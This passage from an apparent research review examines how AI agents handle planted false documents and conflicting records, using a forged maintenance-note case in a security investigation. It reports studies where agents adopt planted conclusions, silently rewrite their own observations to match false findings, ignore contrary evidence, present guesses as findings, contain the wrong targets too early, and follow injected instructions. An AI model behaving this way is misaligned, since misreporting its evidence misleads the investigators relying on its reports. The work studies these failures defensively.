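| Change | Correct answers out of 100 | Solved tasks that switched to the false answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12 | 84.0% |
| General instruction to verify the evidence | 28 | 69.1% |
| Two instructions that separate summaries from records | 67 and 64 | 19.8% and 21.0% |
| A true report that states the right answer replaces one set of records | 63 | 35.8% |

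The large gains came from instructions whose writers knew what the false document looked like. An instruction to trust records over summaries would not help in the backup02 case, where the false document is a record. The general instruction is closer to what an ordinary user might write, and with it more than two thirds of the solved tasks still ended with the false answer. GPT-5.4 did give some weight to the source, as the share that switched fell from 84% to 54% when the same claim came from a hedged post on an anonymous forum.

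In *DRNoise*, the records reveal a flaw in the false account, and the request doesn't mention it. But *DRNoise* scores only the final answer, so an agent that answered "Orison Fabrication" and warned that the shipping records disagree would count as having adopted the false answer.

### False conclusions in long reports

In July 2026, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026, *Is Deep Research Reliable?*) chose a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks. They had a model write documents supporting it and put these where the agents doing the tasks would search. They counted a report as adopting the conclusion only if the report endorsed it, not if it just mentioned or refuted it. The grader, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, agreed with human judgements on 99.7% of a sample of 300 reports.

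Two open agent programs, DeerFlow and WebThinker, were each tested with three models: DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. Without a planted document, no report reached the false conclusion. With one planted document, an average of 54.7% of reports reached it. The rate was only slightly higher with more documents, at 61.0% for three and 58.3% for five. Google's Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one planted document and 54% with three.

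Timing had a much larger effect than quantity. Adoption averaged 40.5% when the document was there from the start, 44.2% when it arrived during the research, and 85.5% when it arrived just before the agent wrote its report. Research done after the document arrives probably gives an agent some chance to find contrary evidence or drop the claim. A check that runs only at the start would miss documents that arrive just before the report is written, when adoption is highest.

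The researchers planted only documents that five models with access to search had all judged misleading, 5,933 in total. Three of those models also ran the agents. This resembles the gap in the tax study, but the five models agreed on every document only because of how the documents were selected. Without a false-flag rate on true documents, it is also unclear how much of the checkers' success came from a tendency to reject documents in general.

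Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on DeerFlow. One was a longer prompt, which told the agent to treat retrieved claims as unverified until it found independent support. The other was a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim.

| Defence | Reports that adopted the false conclusion, range over three models |
| --- | --- |
| None | 60% to 76% |
| Longer prompt | 37% to 57% |
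| Second agent | 20% to 58% |
| Both | 15% to 62% |

The best result, 15%, is a large improvement, but how well the defences worked depended heavily on the model. For Intern-S1-Pro, combining the two defences gave 62%, worse than the prompt alone (57%) or the second agent alone (58%). The second agent searched the same collection as the first, including the planted documents, so it could find apparent support for the claim it was checking.

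Some of the reports that did not adopt the false conclusion may have named the document and refuted it, and others may never have used it. Only the reports that name the document are useful to someone investigating who planted it, and the adoption rate doesn't separate them from the rest.

### Whether models doubt the evidence

A model that adopts a false account may still show some doubt. *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) measured this by asking models to rate false news claims from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). GPT-5 rated the subtlest claims 1.94 on average when it saw no evidence. The rating fell to 1.72 when it saw a crude first draft of fabricated evidence, but rose to 3.91 when it saw a polished version. GPT-5 thus discounted the fabricated evidence only when its faults were visible.

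Belief scores rose by an average of 93% with polished evidence across all the models. But a percentage rise means little on a scale that starts at 1, and a rise of this size isn't clearly an error. The researchers had removed conflicts with well-known facts from the evidence, and human experts rated 89.5% of it credible, so a careful reader with no way to check it might also believe the claim more.

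Step-by-step reasoning didn't make the models more doubtful. For the subtlest claims with polished evidence, Alibaba's Qwen-Turbo averaged 4.05 with reasoning on and 3.36 with it off. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models favour coherence with the text they are given over what they learned in training. That would hurt them when a lie is coherent, but it might make them more likely to notice when a lie contradicts another record. The experiment didn't test this because its evidence contained no such contradiction.

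GPT-5's average belief score fell from 3.91 to 2.81 when it first read a warning from GPT-4.1 describing the purpose behind the evidence. GPT-4.1 had also written the false evidence, and warnings from another model, Qwen2.5 72B, lowered the average only to 3.51. All the claims were false, so these scores don't show whether such warnings would also make a model doubt honest evidence.

When models do doubt evidence, they can doubt the wrong evidence. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judge claims using search results. The share of wrong verdicts rose from 7.9% without false passages to 40.2% when one passage in ten was false. These rates exclude abstentions, so they don't count cases where a model grew suspicious and declined to answer.

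In a separate test, Zhan and colleagues reworded claims to sound cautious ("results suggest") or certain ("results prove"). The models wrongly rejected 14.5% of true claims in the cautious wording and 6.8% in the certain wording. Cautious wording did not make the models better at rejecting false claims. A model could therefore believe a confident forger over an honest witness who says "I think it was about two."

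Models can also rewrite what they saw to fit a false account. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), a pilot study from August, had agents read a medical image and then gave them a false finding. The study grouped the cases where an agent switched to the false finding by model and by the source of the finding. In ten of the eleven groups, no explanation mentioned a disagreement, and in the other, 2 of 13 did. One agent first described the patient's diaphragm as normally curved. After reading a false report attributed to a radiologist, it wrote that the curve was gone and cited the image as its reason.

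Someone who read only the final explanation would not learn that the agent had seen anything different. This is worse than an invented reconciliation, which leaves both observations in the answer for a reader to question. However, the study counted flags only among agents that gave in, so the count excludes agents that resisted and explained why.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined runs that failed because of the agents' own errors rather than planted accounts. In 68 of these runs, evidence against the error appeared in the agents' input or messages before the error's effects showed. In 41 of the 68, no agent mentioned that evidence. In 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on, and in 7 an agent acted on it. In one run, a checking agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. The counts cover only failed runs, so they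 leave out any agents that caught an error in time.

In *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026), models investigating cyber threats largely judged corrupted evidence by how many tools agreed, a habit that forged logs can exploit.

The table compares the main studies with the three requirements.

| Study | Does other evidence expose the flaw? | Does the request leave flaws unmentioned? | What it counts |
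| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Flags |
| Sclar and colleagues | Yes | No, it asks for errors | Flags and their location |
| *DRNoise* | Yes | Yes | Adopted answers |
| Zhu and colleagues | Yes, if the agent searches further | Yes | Adopted conclusions |
| Wan and colleagues | No, by design | No, it asks how credible a claim is | Belief scores |
| Zhan and colleagues | Often, through the true passages | No, it asks for a verdict on a claim | Wrong verdicts, without abstentions |

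None of them counts reconciliations. The stories about Mary the vegetarian come no nearer, since there the models rated coherence when asked to.

### Explaining a contradiction away

How often models reconcile a lie with the evidence unprompted is therefore unknown, but there is evidence of how well they can do it. Chan and colleagues first reported in March 2026 on models that had to explain how two conflicting statements could both be true, and later added the GPT-5.6 models. These are the success rates for 6 of the 13 models they tested:

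| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.1% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 44.1% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 35.4% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 44.1% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 11.3% | 16.4% |

Even with reasoning on, a fifth of GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations failed because they contradicted the first statement. In an investigation, an explanation like that discards one of the records it is supposed to reconcile, with no indication that it has done so.

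Turning reasoning on helped every model, but among answers written with reasoning, doubling the length of the reasoning went with 44% lower odds of success, after allowing for the model and for how many human annotators had called the pair a contradiction. For a model that succeeds half the time at one length, that would mean succeeding about 36% of the time at double the length. Chan and colleagues suggest that the models may overthink. Some pairs may also be hard in ways that the annotators' votes don't capture, which would lead to both long reasoning and failure.

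The automatic judge, Gemma 4 31B, is another source of doubt. It agreed only moderately with two human annotators, though they agreed with each other only slightly better. When the annotators agreed, the judge matched them 82% of the time.

If a capable model tries hard and can't find any way for two records to both be true, an investigator has some evidence that one of them is false. In support of this, Chan and colleagues found that explanations failed more often for pairs that more people had called contradictory. But their models had to produce an explanation for every pair, and a fluent explanation of a real contradiction hides the failure from an investigator.

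Reconciling contradictory statements is often right. Chan and colleagues describe a friend who says he loves French food but avoids the local French restaurants. Perhaps he only likes home cooking, or can't afford to eat out. They also note that American courts try to read the clauses of a contract so that all of them have effect. Both practices assume that the speaker or drafter meant to be consistent and honest. That assumption is false for a planted account, and whoever planted it benefits when a reader assumes good faith.

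Whether an explanation is good inference therefore depends partly on how common forgery is. Suppose that, for an honest maintenance note, a clock fault produces a conflict like the one in the backup02 case 1 time in 500. Suppose also that 1 forged note in 10 contains a mistake of this kind. By Bayes' rule, the conflict makes forgery 50 times as likely relative to honesty as it was before. With these invented figures, the result depends on the setting:

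| Setting | Share of notes that are forged | Probability of forgery, given the conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine audit | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% |
| Suspected theft | 1 in 100 | 34% |
| An intruder could write to the file | 1 in 10 | 85% |

A model that attributes the conflict between the two records to clock error is almost certainly right in the routine audit but probably wrong if there is an intruder in the system. The investigator may know which setting applies, but a model given only the records may lack that information.

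Checking the explanation helps in every setting. A clock fault should shift everything the machine recorded, so if other events appear at the same second on both machines, the clocks don't explain the conflict. If backup02 was deleted and re-created, the directory log should contain a deletion entry, so that explanation also fails if the log normally records deletions and has none for this account. Chan and colleagues treat their task, proposing explanations, as only the first of two stages, with the second being to test them and choose the best. A model that states the first explanation it finds as fact skips the testing, and if the note is forged, the investigator then has no reason to look at it again.

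## Conflicting records in security investigations

To test whether a clock fault explains the backup02 conflict, an investigator needs to know what each recorded time means and who could have written it. A model that does the investigating needs the same information. It usually starts from an alert, searches logs, reads tickets, and writes a report on whether someone broke in and what they did. These are the main kinds of record it reads:

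| Record | What it contains | What fills it in | Who could make it false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | A warning about a suspicious event | A detection program, from other logs | Anyone who can alter those logs |
| Sign-in log | Account, time, network address, description of the visitor's software | The directory or cloud provider, except for the software description | The visitor, for the software description; whoever controls the directory, for the rest |
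| File times | When someone created, changed or opened a file | The operating system | Anyone with permission to change the file's attributes |
| Audit log | Programs started, files written, connections opened | The core of the operating system | Whoever controls the machine |
| Ticket or note | What somebody wrote about the work | A person | Anyone with access to the ticket system |

One record can mix reliable and unreliable fields. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) separates the fields in cloud logs that the provider determines from those that the client supplies. The client chooses the file names, request settings and software descriptions, and the provider copies them word for word. The paper recommends linking events only by fields that the provider determines, such as the identity, credential, network address and resource. The investigation then does not rely on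 a name like "planned_backup" that an intruder gave to a stolen file.

Even the fields the provider fills in itself identify only the credential, so a thief who signs in with a stolen password leaves a genuine record in the owner's name.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that help run networks and computer systems, ranks sources by trust. It treats tickets, chats, outside documents and log lines that users can influence as untrusted. Internal manuals and reports on past incidents are semi-trusted, because they can be out of date or altered. This ranking favours the directory log over the maintenance note, but it would mislead a model if the intruder controlled the machine that writes the log.

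### Innocent and hostile causes

*SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), short for "systematization of knowledge", a label for reviews in computer security, is the most thorough account of why recorded times conflict. It reviews how intrusion detection programs use time. Heinzl and Nissl point out that a timestamp can mean when an event happened according to the machine that recorded it, when the record reached the central log store, or when a file last changed according to the file itself. Two correct records can therefore give different times for one event.

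The table lists common conflicts, with innocent and hostile causes for each. Changing a file's timestamps to hide when someone modified it is called timestomping.

| What the records show | Innocent causes | Hostile causes | What helps to tell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Events on two machines in an impossible order | Clock drift; one machine logs in local time and the other in UTC, the world's reference time | Someone changed a clock, or interfered with the service that sets it | Events that both machines recorded, and any record of a clock change |
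| A file's last-changed time is earlier than a recorded write to it | A program copied or unpacked the file and kept its original time | Timestomping | An audit record of the operation that set the time |
| An account acts, but no record shows its creation | Sampling, expired or late records, or a logging program that dropped entries under load | Someone deleted the record | Whether other records from the same source and period are missing too |
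| Different accounts appear to do one person's work | The cloud provider issues temporary credentials for each session | Someone used a stolen credential | The provider's record of who obtained each credential |

Clock error is the easiest cause to reason about, because it has a simple rule. Suppose each machine's clock is off by at most a known amount, *δ*. Event A then certainly came before event B if

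time of B − time of A > *δ*<sub>A</sub> + *δ*<sub>B</sub>

If two machines' clocks are each accurate to within 10 seconds, events recorded on them must be more than 20 seconds apart before their order is certain. An investigator needs evidence for that 10-second limit, however. Heinzl and Nissl cite a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers in which only about 74% were within 10 seconds of a reference clock. Servers may keep better time now, but an investigator can't assume it. An unknown but constant offset does less harm, because it distorts only comparisons between machines and doesn't change the order of events on each one.

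Records are often missing for reasons other than tampering. For *APTInvestBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) generated logs of simulated intrusions, then removed records in ways that imitate real security teams' practice. The full logs held enough evidence to establish 97.3% of the attackers' actions. That share fell to 65.3% when each log kept only its last four to eight hours, depending on its type, to 94.7% when half of the groups of network events were randomly dropped, and to 85.3% when the evidence for selected actions was deliberately deleted. The size of each loss reflects the researchers' settings, so the figures don't show whether expiry or tampering destroys more evidence in practice. They do show that a missing record is weak evidence of deletion where logs expire within hours. The test's instructions to the models include a useful warning that an alert is not necessarily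 false if a search for its source returns no records.

Schneider, Ramming and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 123 papers on anti-forensics, or techniques that obstruct forensic investigation. Falsifying or manipulating data was the most studied method (42 papers), ahead of hiding data (29), attacking forensic tools (25) and wiping traces (19). These figures can't be used to estimate how often a conflicting record is forged, because they count papers rather than crimes. About half of the papers concern data storage, compared with four on networks and three on cloud services, so investigators have much more research to draw on for a suspicious file timestamp than for a suspicious cloud sign-in.

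Many definitions of anti-forensics require intent, which conflicting timestamps alone don't establish. A program that preserves a file's old timestamp when copying it produces the same mismatch as an intruder who resets the timestamp. Heinzl and Nissl treat such a mismatch as a contradiction only under a stated assumption, such as that a file's modification time equals the time of the last recorded write. Before calling it tampering, the investigator must rule out benign operations that preserve timestamps, clock error, and confusion between two files or accounts. Further evidence could explain away nearly every conflict between logs until someone has resolved any questions about the clocks, the identities and whether the records are complete.

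How much the records can prove also depends on what the attacker could reach. Heinzl and Nissl distinguish four powers:

- **Changing a file's times.** A separate audit log may still hold a record of the change.
- **Deleting or delaying single records.** Logs designed to reveal later changes can expose some of this.
- **Controlling one machine or its logging program.** Records from other machines remain available for comparison.
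- **Controlling every source.** The records alone can no longer establish that an unrecorded event took place.

Records can pass every check of their times and still be false, because a careful forger, unlike the backup02 forger, would leave no conflict to find. Detection researchers have mostly set this problem aside. In 28 of the 38 papers whose assumptions Heinzl and Nissl checked, the researchers trusted the evidence or declared tampering out of scope. None stated which conclusions would still hold if records were deleted, delayed or forged.

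### Checking the backup02 records

The example has only two records so far. An investigator would ask for more, such as the database server's own log and the time the ticket system saved the note. Suppose these exist and local time is one hour ahead of UTC.

| Record | Time as written | Clock | Local time | Possible error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directory log: backup02 created | 03:15 | Local | 03:15 | 1 minute |
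| Database log: backup02 copied the customer database | 02:31 | UTC | 03:31 | 1 minute |
| Note: backup02 copied the customer database | 01:40 | Not stated | 01:40, or 02:40 if the writer used UTC | 10 minutes |
| Ticket system: note saved | 03:52 | Local | 03:52 | 1 minute |

1. **Put all the times on one clock.** As written, the database log has backup02 copying the data 44 minutes before the account existed. That conflict disappears after conversion, because 02:31 UTC is 03:31 local time. The note's conflict doesn't disappear. Its time falls before 03:15 whichever clock the writer used.
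2. **Order the events.** The account's creation, the copy in the database log and the saving of the note are each at least 16 minutes apart, far more than the two minutes of possible clock error. The note's time is 95 or 35 minutes before the creation, and the combined error there is only 11 minutes. The order is therefore certain, provided the error limits are right.
3. **Test each event against what must come before it.** The copy in the database log comes after the account's creation, so it passes this test, and the copy in the note fails it. The failure depends on there having been no earlier backup02, which is a claim about records that are absent. Heinzl and Nissl warn that a late or corrected record can overturn a conclusion of this type. The investigator should confirm that the directory log covers the hours before 01:40 and contains no earlier creation or deletion of the account.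 Many directories also give each account an internal identifier that they never reuse. If the database log includes it, the investigator can check that the account that made the copy is the one created at 03:15.
4. **Ask which source an intruder could have altered.** Writing the note takes only access to the ticket system. Altering the directory log takes much more, but an intruder who could create accounts had administrator rights there, so the log isn't beyond suspicion. Someone hiding a theft would gain little by inventing the 03:15 entry, however, since it makes the account look new. A copy of the entry on a separate log server would strengthen it further.
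5. **Report the conflict with its rival explanations.** The report should name both records, give the converted times, and list what could still explain the difference.

At least three explanations remain, and each predicts something else that the investigator can look for:

| Explanation | What else the investigator should find |
| --- | --- |
| The writer got the time wrong | A request for the work, made before 03:15, and a writer who confirms it |
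| An earlier account had the same name | Its creation and deletion in the directory log, and a second copy near 01:40 in the database log |
| Someone wrote the note to disguise a theft | No earlier request, and perhaps a sign-in that the note's supposed writer doesn't recognise |

The save time of 03:52 does not show which explanation is correct, because people often write up work afterwards, honestly or not. The initial probability of the third explanation depends on how common forgery is in that setting.

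A good report might therefore read: "According to the note, backup02 copied the database at 01:40, but the directory log shows that the account was created at 03:15, and the database log shows the copy at 03:31. A time-zone difference does not explain this. The note's writer may have got the time wrong, an earlier account may have had the same name, or the note may be false. I have found no request for the work."

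### What the security benchmarks plant

Four studies from 2026 test models on related work. None describes planting records that contradict each other, so they can't show how often a model would find or mention the conflict in the backup02 records. They do measure other model behaviors that would affect the result.

*OpenSec* (Barnes, January 2026) tests whether models act too soon. In each simulated incident, an attacker sends a deceptive email, uses stolen passwords, moves to other machines, reaches the data and tries to send it out. The defending model has 15 steps to read logs, alerts and emails. It can also contain the attack by isolating a machine, blocking a web domain or resetting a user's account. The table below shows the results for 40 incidents per model, in percent except for the last column. The third column of figures can be calculated from the first two.

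| Model | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with a wrong containment | Wrong containment, among incidents with any | Containments that followed a check of trusted evidence | Average step of first containment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 37.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3 | 75 | 57.5 | 77 | 42.9 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5 | 65 | 70 | 54.2 | 9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5 | 45 | 72 | 39.2 | 10.6 |

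Barnes concludes that the models identify the real threat when they act, but lack restraint. GPT-5.2 contained something in every incident, on average after about a quarter of the available steps. Sonnet 4.5 waited longest and had the fewest incidents with a wrong containment, which Barnes takes as a sign of partial calibration. But when it acted, it was wrong about as often as DeepSeek 3.2. Sonnet 4.5's lower overall rate of wrong containment comes mostly from the 15 incidents in which it contained nothing, and the scoring does not penalize letting an attack continue.

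Every incident included a real attack, so a wrong containment here means isolating or blocking the wrong target during one. These are not false-flag rates, which would require incidents where nothing had happened. (The paper also contains a conflict of its own. It counts 20 scenarios of standard difficulty in its evaluation set and then reports using 40.)

The adversarial evidence in *OpenSec* consists of injected instructions, which are commands to the model placed in an email or log. Commands written to fit the incident succeeded in 15% to 25% of cases, and crude ones in 0% to 7%. A model could resist all of these and still believe the maintenance note, which contains no commands. The benchmark labels each source by how far the defender can trust it, but Barnes has not yet analysed whether models give less weight to less trusted sources. That analysis would be more relevant to planted accounts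 than the injection rates are.

Models are also too suspicious when they only have to read logs. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (June 2026), Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues gave five models operating-system logs from 51 scenarios, 15 of them entirely harmless. The models had to decide whether an alert was real, or find how an attacker kept access, moved to other machines or took data. Several did well at finding stolen data, but in the other tasks they frequently reported harmless activity as an attack. Their explanations suggest that unusual names and large volumes of activity triggered these false alarms.

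When the models correctly identified an attack, their explanations were fairly accurate. But their sensitivity to names and volumes makes a correct verdict on a case like backup02 harder to interpret. These models tend to flag an unfamiliar account copying a whole database at night as suspicious, so a model could correctly call the copy a theft without comparing 01:40 with 03:15. The same tendency could lead it to treat ordinary clock drift as tampering, though the study didn't test that.

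*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) shows how often a right answer can lack support. In the study, two models, Luna and Sonnet, had to reconstruct what AI agents had done in a simulated bank. In one case, an agent read a bill and then sent money to the account number on it. The agent had to name the inputs behind its action and wrote "in-3". The models had to work out which record it had cited.

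To answer from the evidence, a model needs the table that links "in-3" to the bill. The researchers supplied the table in one version and withheld it in another. Without it, the correct answer is that the evidence is insufficient. Sonnet named the bill both times. The researchers scored each answer separately on whether it matched the complete record and whether the evidence the model was given supported it.

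Sonnet found every earlier record containing the relevant value in all 64 cases. In 28 cases, the question about the citation could be answered only with the missing table, and Sonnet gave an unsupported answer in 26 of them. Of those 26 answers, 22 matched the complete record, so a benchmark that compared only the answers would have marked them correct. Both models gave supported answers more often when they had the table, but changing the style of the labels did not reliably help.

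Sonnet's guess was often sensible, since the bill was the only earlier record containing that account number. An investigator could use a report that the agent "probably" meant the bill, but Sonnet presented its guesses as findings, and 4 of the 26 were wrong. The equivalent in a security report would be stating that an administrator named in a ticket had created backup02 when no record connects the two.

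### When the logs change

*APTInvestBench*, published in September, tests whether a model's report remains supported when the available logs change. The benchmark contains 56 simulated intrusions and 16.4 million log records, and fewer than 0.07% of the records come from attacks. The main test uses ten of the intrusions. Each model starts with three leads, one real and two harmless, and has to cite specific records for every action it reports. Wang and colleagues determined beforehand which combinations of records are enough to establish each action. About 70% of actions need at least two records. For example, one record may show that process 4112 created a file, and a second is needed to show which program was running as process 4112.

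On average, eleven models found enough evidence for 44.3% of the provable actions but cited enough for only 25.0%. The researchers then compared reports based on all the logs with reports based only on endpoint logs, which record activity on computers and exclude separate network monitoring. They counted only actions that both sets of logs could prove.

The share of actions with sufficient citations fell only slightly between the first and second reports, from 27.5% to 25.9%, but 35.5% of the actions that the first reports had supported no longer had enough citations in the second. Out of 1,000 provable actions, the first reports supported 275. The second reports lost about 98 of these and gained about 82 others, leaving 259. Someone relying on the second report would have a similar amount of evidence about a noticeably different set of events. Part of this turnover may be ordinary variation,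 since two runs on identical logs can also differ.

In 72.7% of the losses, the model had not retrieved enough evidence the second time. In the other 27.3%, it had retrieved the evidence but didn't cite it. One agent searched for web-access logs that weren't available and never found the endpoint records that would have proved the same action.

This benchmark comes closest to tampering when the researchers delete all the sufficient evidence for a chosen action. The deletion leaves a gap but no false statement, so a model could handle it by admitting that it doesn't know. The backup02 note is a different problem because it fills the gap with a false answer. The citation results are still relevant, because if models often fail to cite two records that together prove an action, they may well fail to cite two records that together expose a lie.

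### Checks outside the model

Since models suspect too much, act too soon and cite too little, some researchers propose checks that don't depend on their judgement. Bilal and colleagues suggest testing whether three kinds of data agree:

- Metrics are measurements taken over time, such as the traffic leaving a server.
- Traces follow a single request through the programs that handle it.
- Logs are written entries about separate events.

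A program first summarises each kind in comparable terms, giving *φ*<sub>m</sub>, *φ*<sub>t</sub> and *φ*<sub>ℓ</sub>. It then calculates

Consistent = 1 if *d*(*φ*<sub>m</sub>, *φ*<sub>t</sub>, *φ*<sub>ℓ</sub>) ≤ *δ*, and 0 otherwise

Here *d* measures the disagreement, for example as the largest difference between any two summaries. The threshold *δ* is the most disagreement the system tolerates and is unrelated to the clock error above. The survey recommends setting *δ* on clean data before any test with an attacker.

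Suppose each summary estimates how much of the customer database left the server between 01:30 and 02:00, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. Someone has added a false log entry about a copy at 01:40, so the estimate from the logs is 1.0. The estimate from the traffic measurements is 0.05, and the estimate from the traces is 0. The largest difference, between the logs and the traces, is 1.0. This is above a threshold of, for example, 0.2, so the check fails. The formula wouldn't cover the maintenance note, because it isn't a metric, a trace or a log entry. A system would first have to turn the note into a claim of the same form, that a full copy left at about 01:40, and then compare that claim with the measurements.

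Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that sources that share a cause can agree and still be wrong. If all three kinds of data come from the database server, whoever controls that server may be able to change them all. An innocent fault, such as a wrong clock on the server, would also shift all three by the same amount and leave them in agreement. Measurements from a network device that the server doesn't control would be a better comparison. The survey proposes the formula without test results, and a failed check should lead only to further confirmation or to less freedom for the agent to act. It could also trigger a separate request for the model to look only for contradictions, as in the tax study.

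The survey also recommends that agents stop and hand over to a person in certain situations, such as after repeated contradictory observations. The survey proposes scoring how well an agent chooses when to stop by taking the share of cases with insufficient evidence in which it stops and subtracting the share of cases with sufficient evidence in which it stops. In an invented example, an agent stops in 42 of 50 cases with insufficient evidence and in 6 of 50 with sufficient evidence, so it scores 0.84 − 0.12 = 0.72. An agent that always stops or never stops scores 0. The measure could cover contradictory records if someone labelled in advance which cases those records make impossible to decide.

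Another check is to trace every item in a report back to its source. Khatiwala, Addai and Xu (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model*, tried this on a copy of one mobile device's storage, which contained 2,864 databases. Before the model saw any data, a program gave each row an identifier made up of a short code calculated from the device, file location and database name, followed by the table name and row number. The model extracted items such as names, messages and email addresses, and each item kept its identifier, so anyone who doubts an item can look up the original row.

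The model extracted 42 items from 2,000 rows, and 40 were correct according to published solutions and expert analysis. After the researchers merged items with the same identifier, 24 of 26 records were correct, as were 68 of the 72 connections the system drew between them. The reported 100% rate of finding relevant evidence assumes that the model missed nothing, so it isn't a measurement. These results also come from one device, which is a small basis for any general rate.

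The study unintentionally shows why the identifiers matter. Its instructions tell the model to correct inconsistencies in the data, but an investigator looking for contradictions would want those left alone. In one published example, the email address in the raw row is two letters longer than the one in the cleaned-up result, which the model gave its highest confidence score, 10. The difference may just be an error in the paper, but either way, readers can spot it only because both versions are available under the same identifier.

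These identifiers show where a row was, but not whether its contents are original. They don't include the row's contents, so they stay the same if someone edits the row before the investigator copies the device. Logs that reveal later changes would help detect such edits, but they would not help with the maintenance note, which was already false when its writer saved it.
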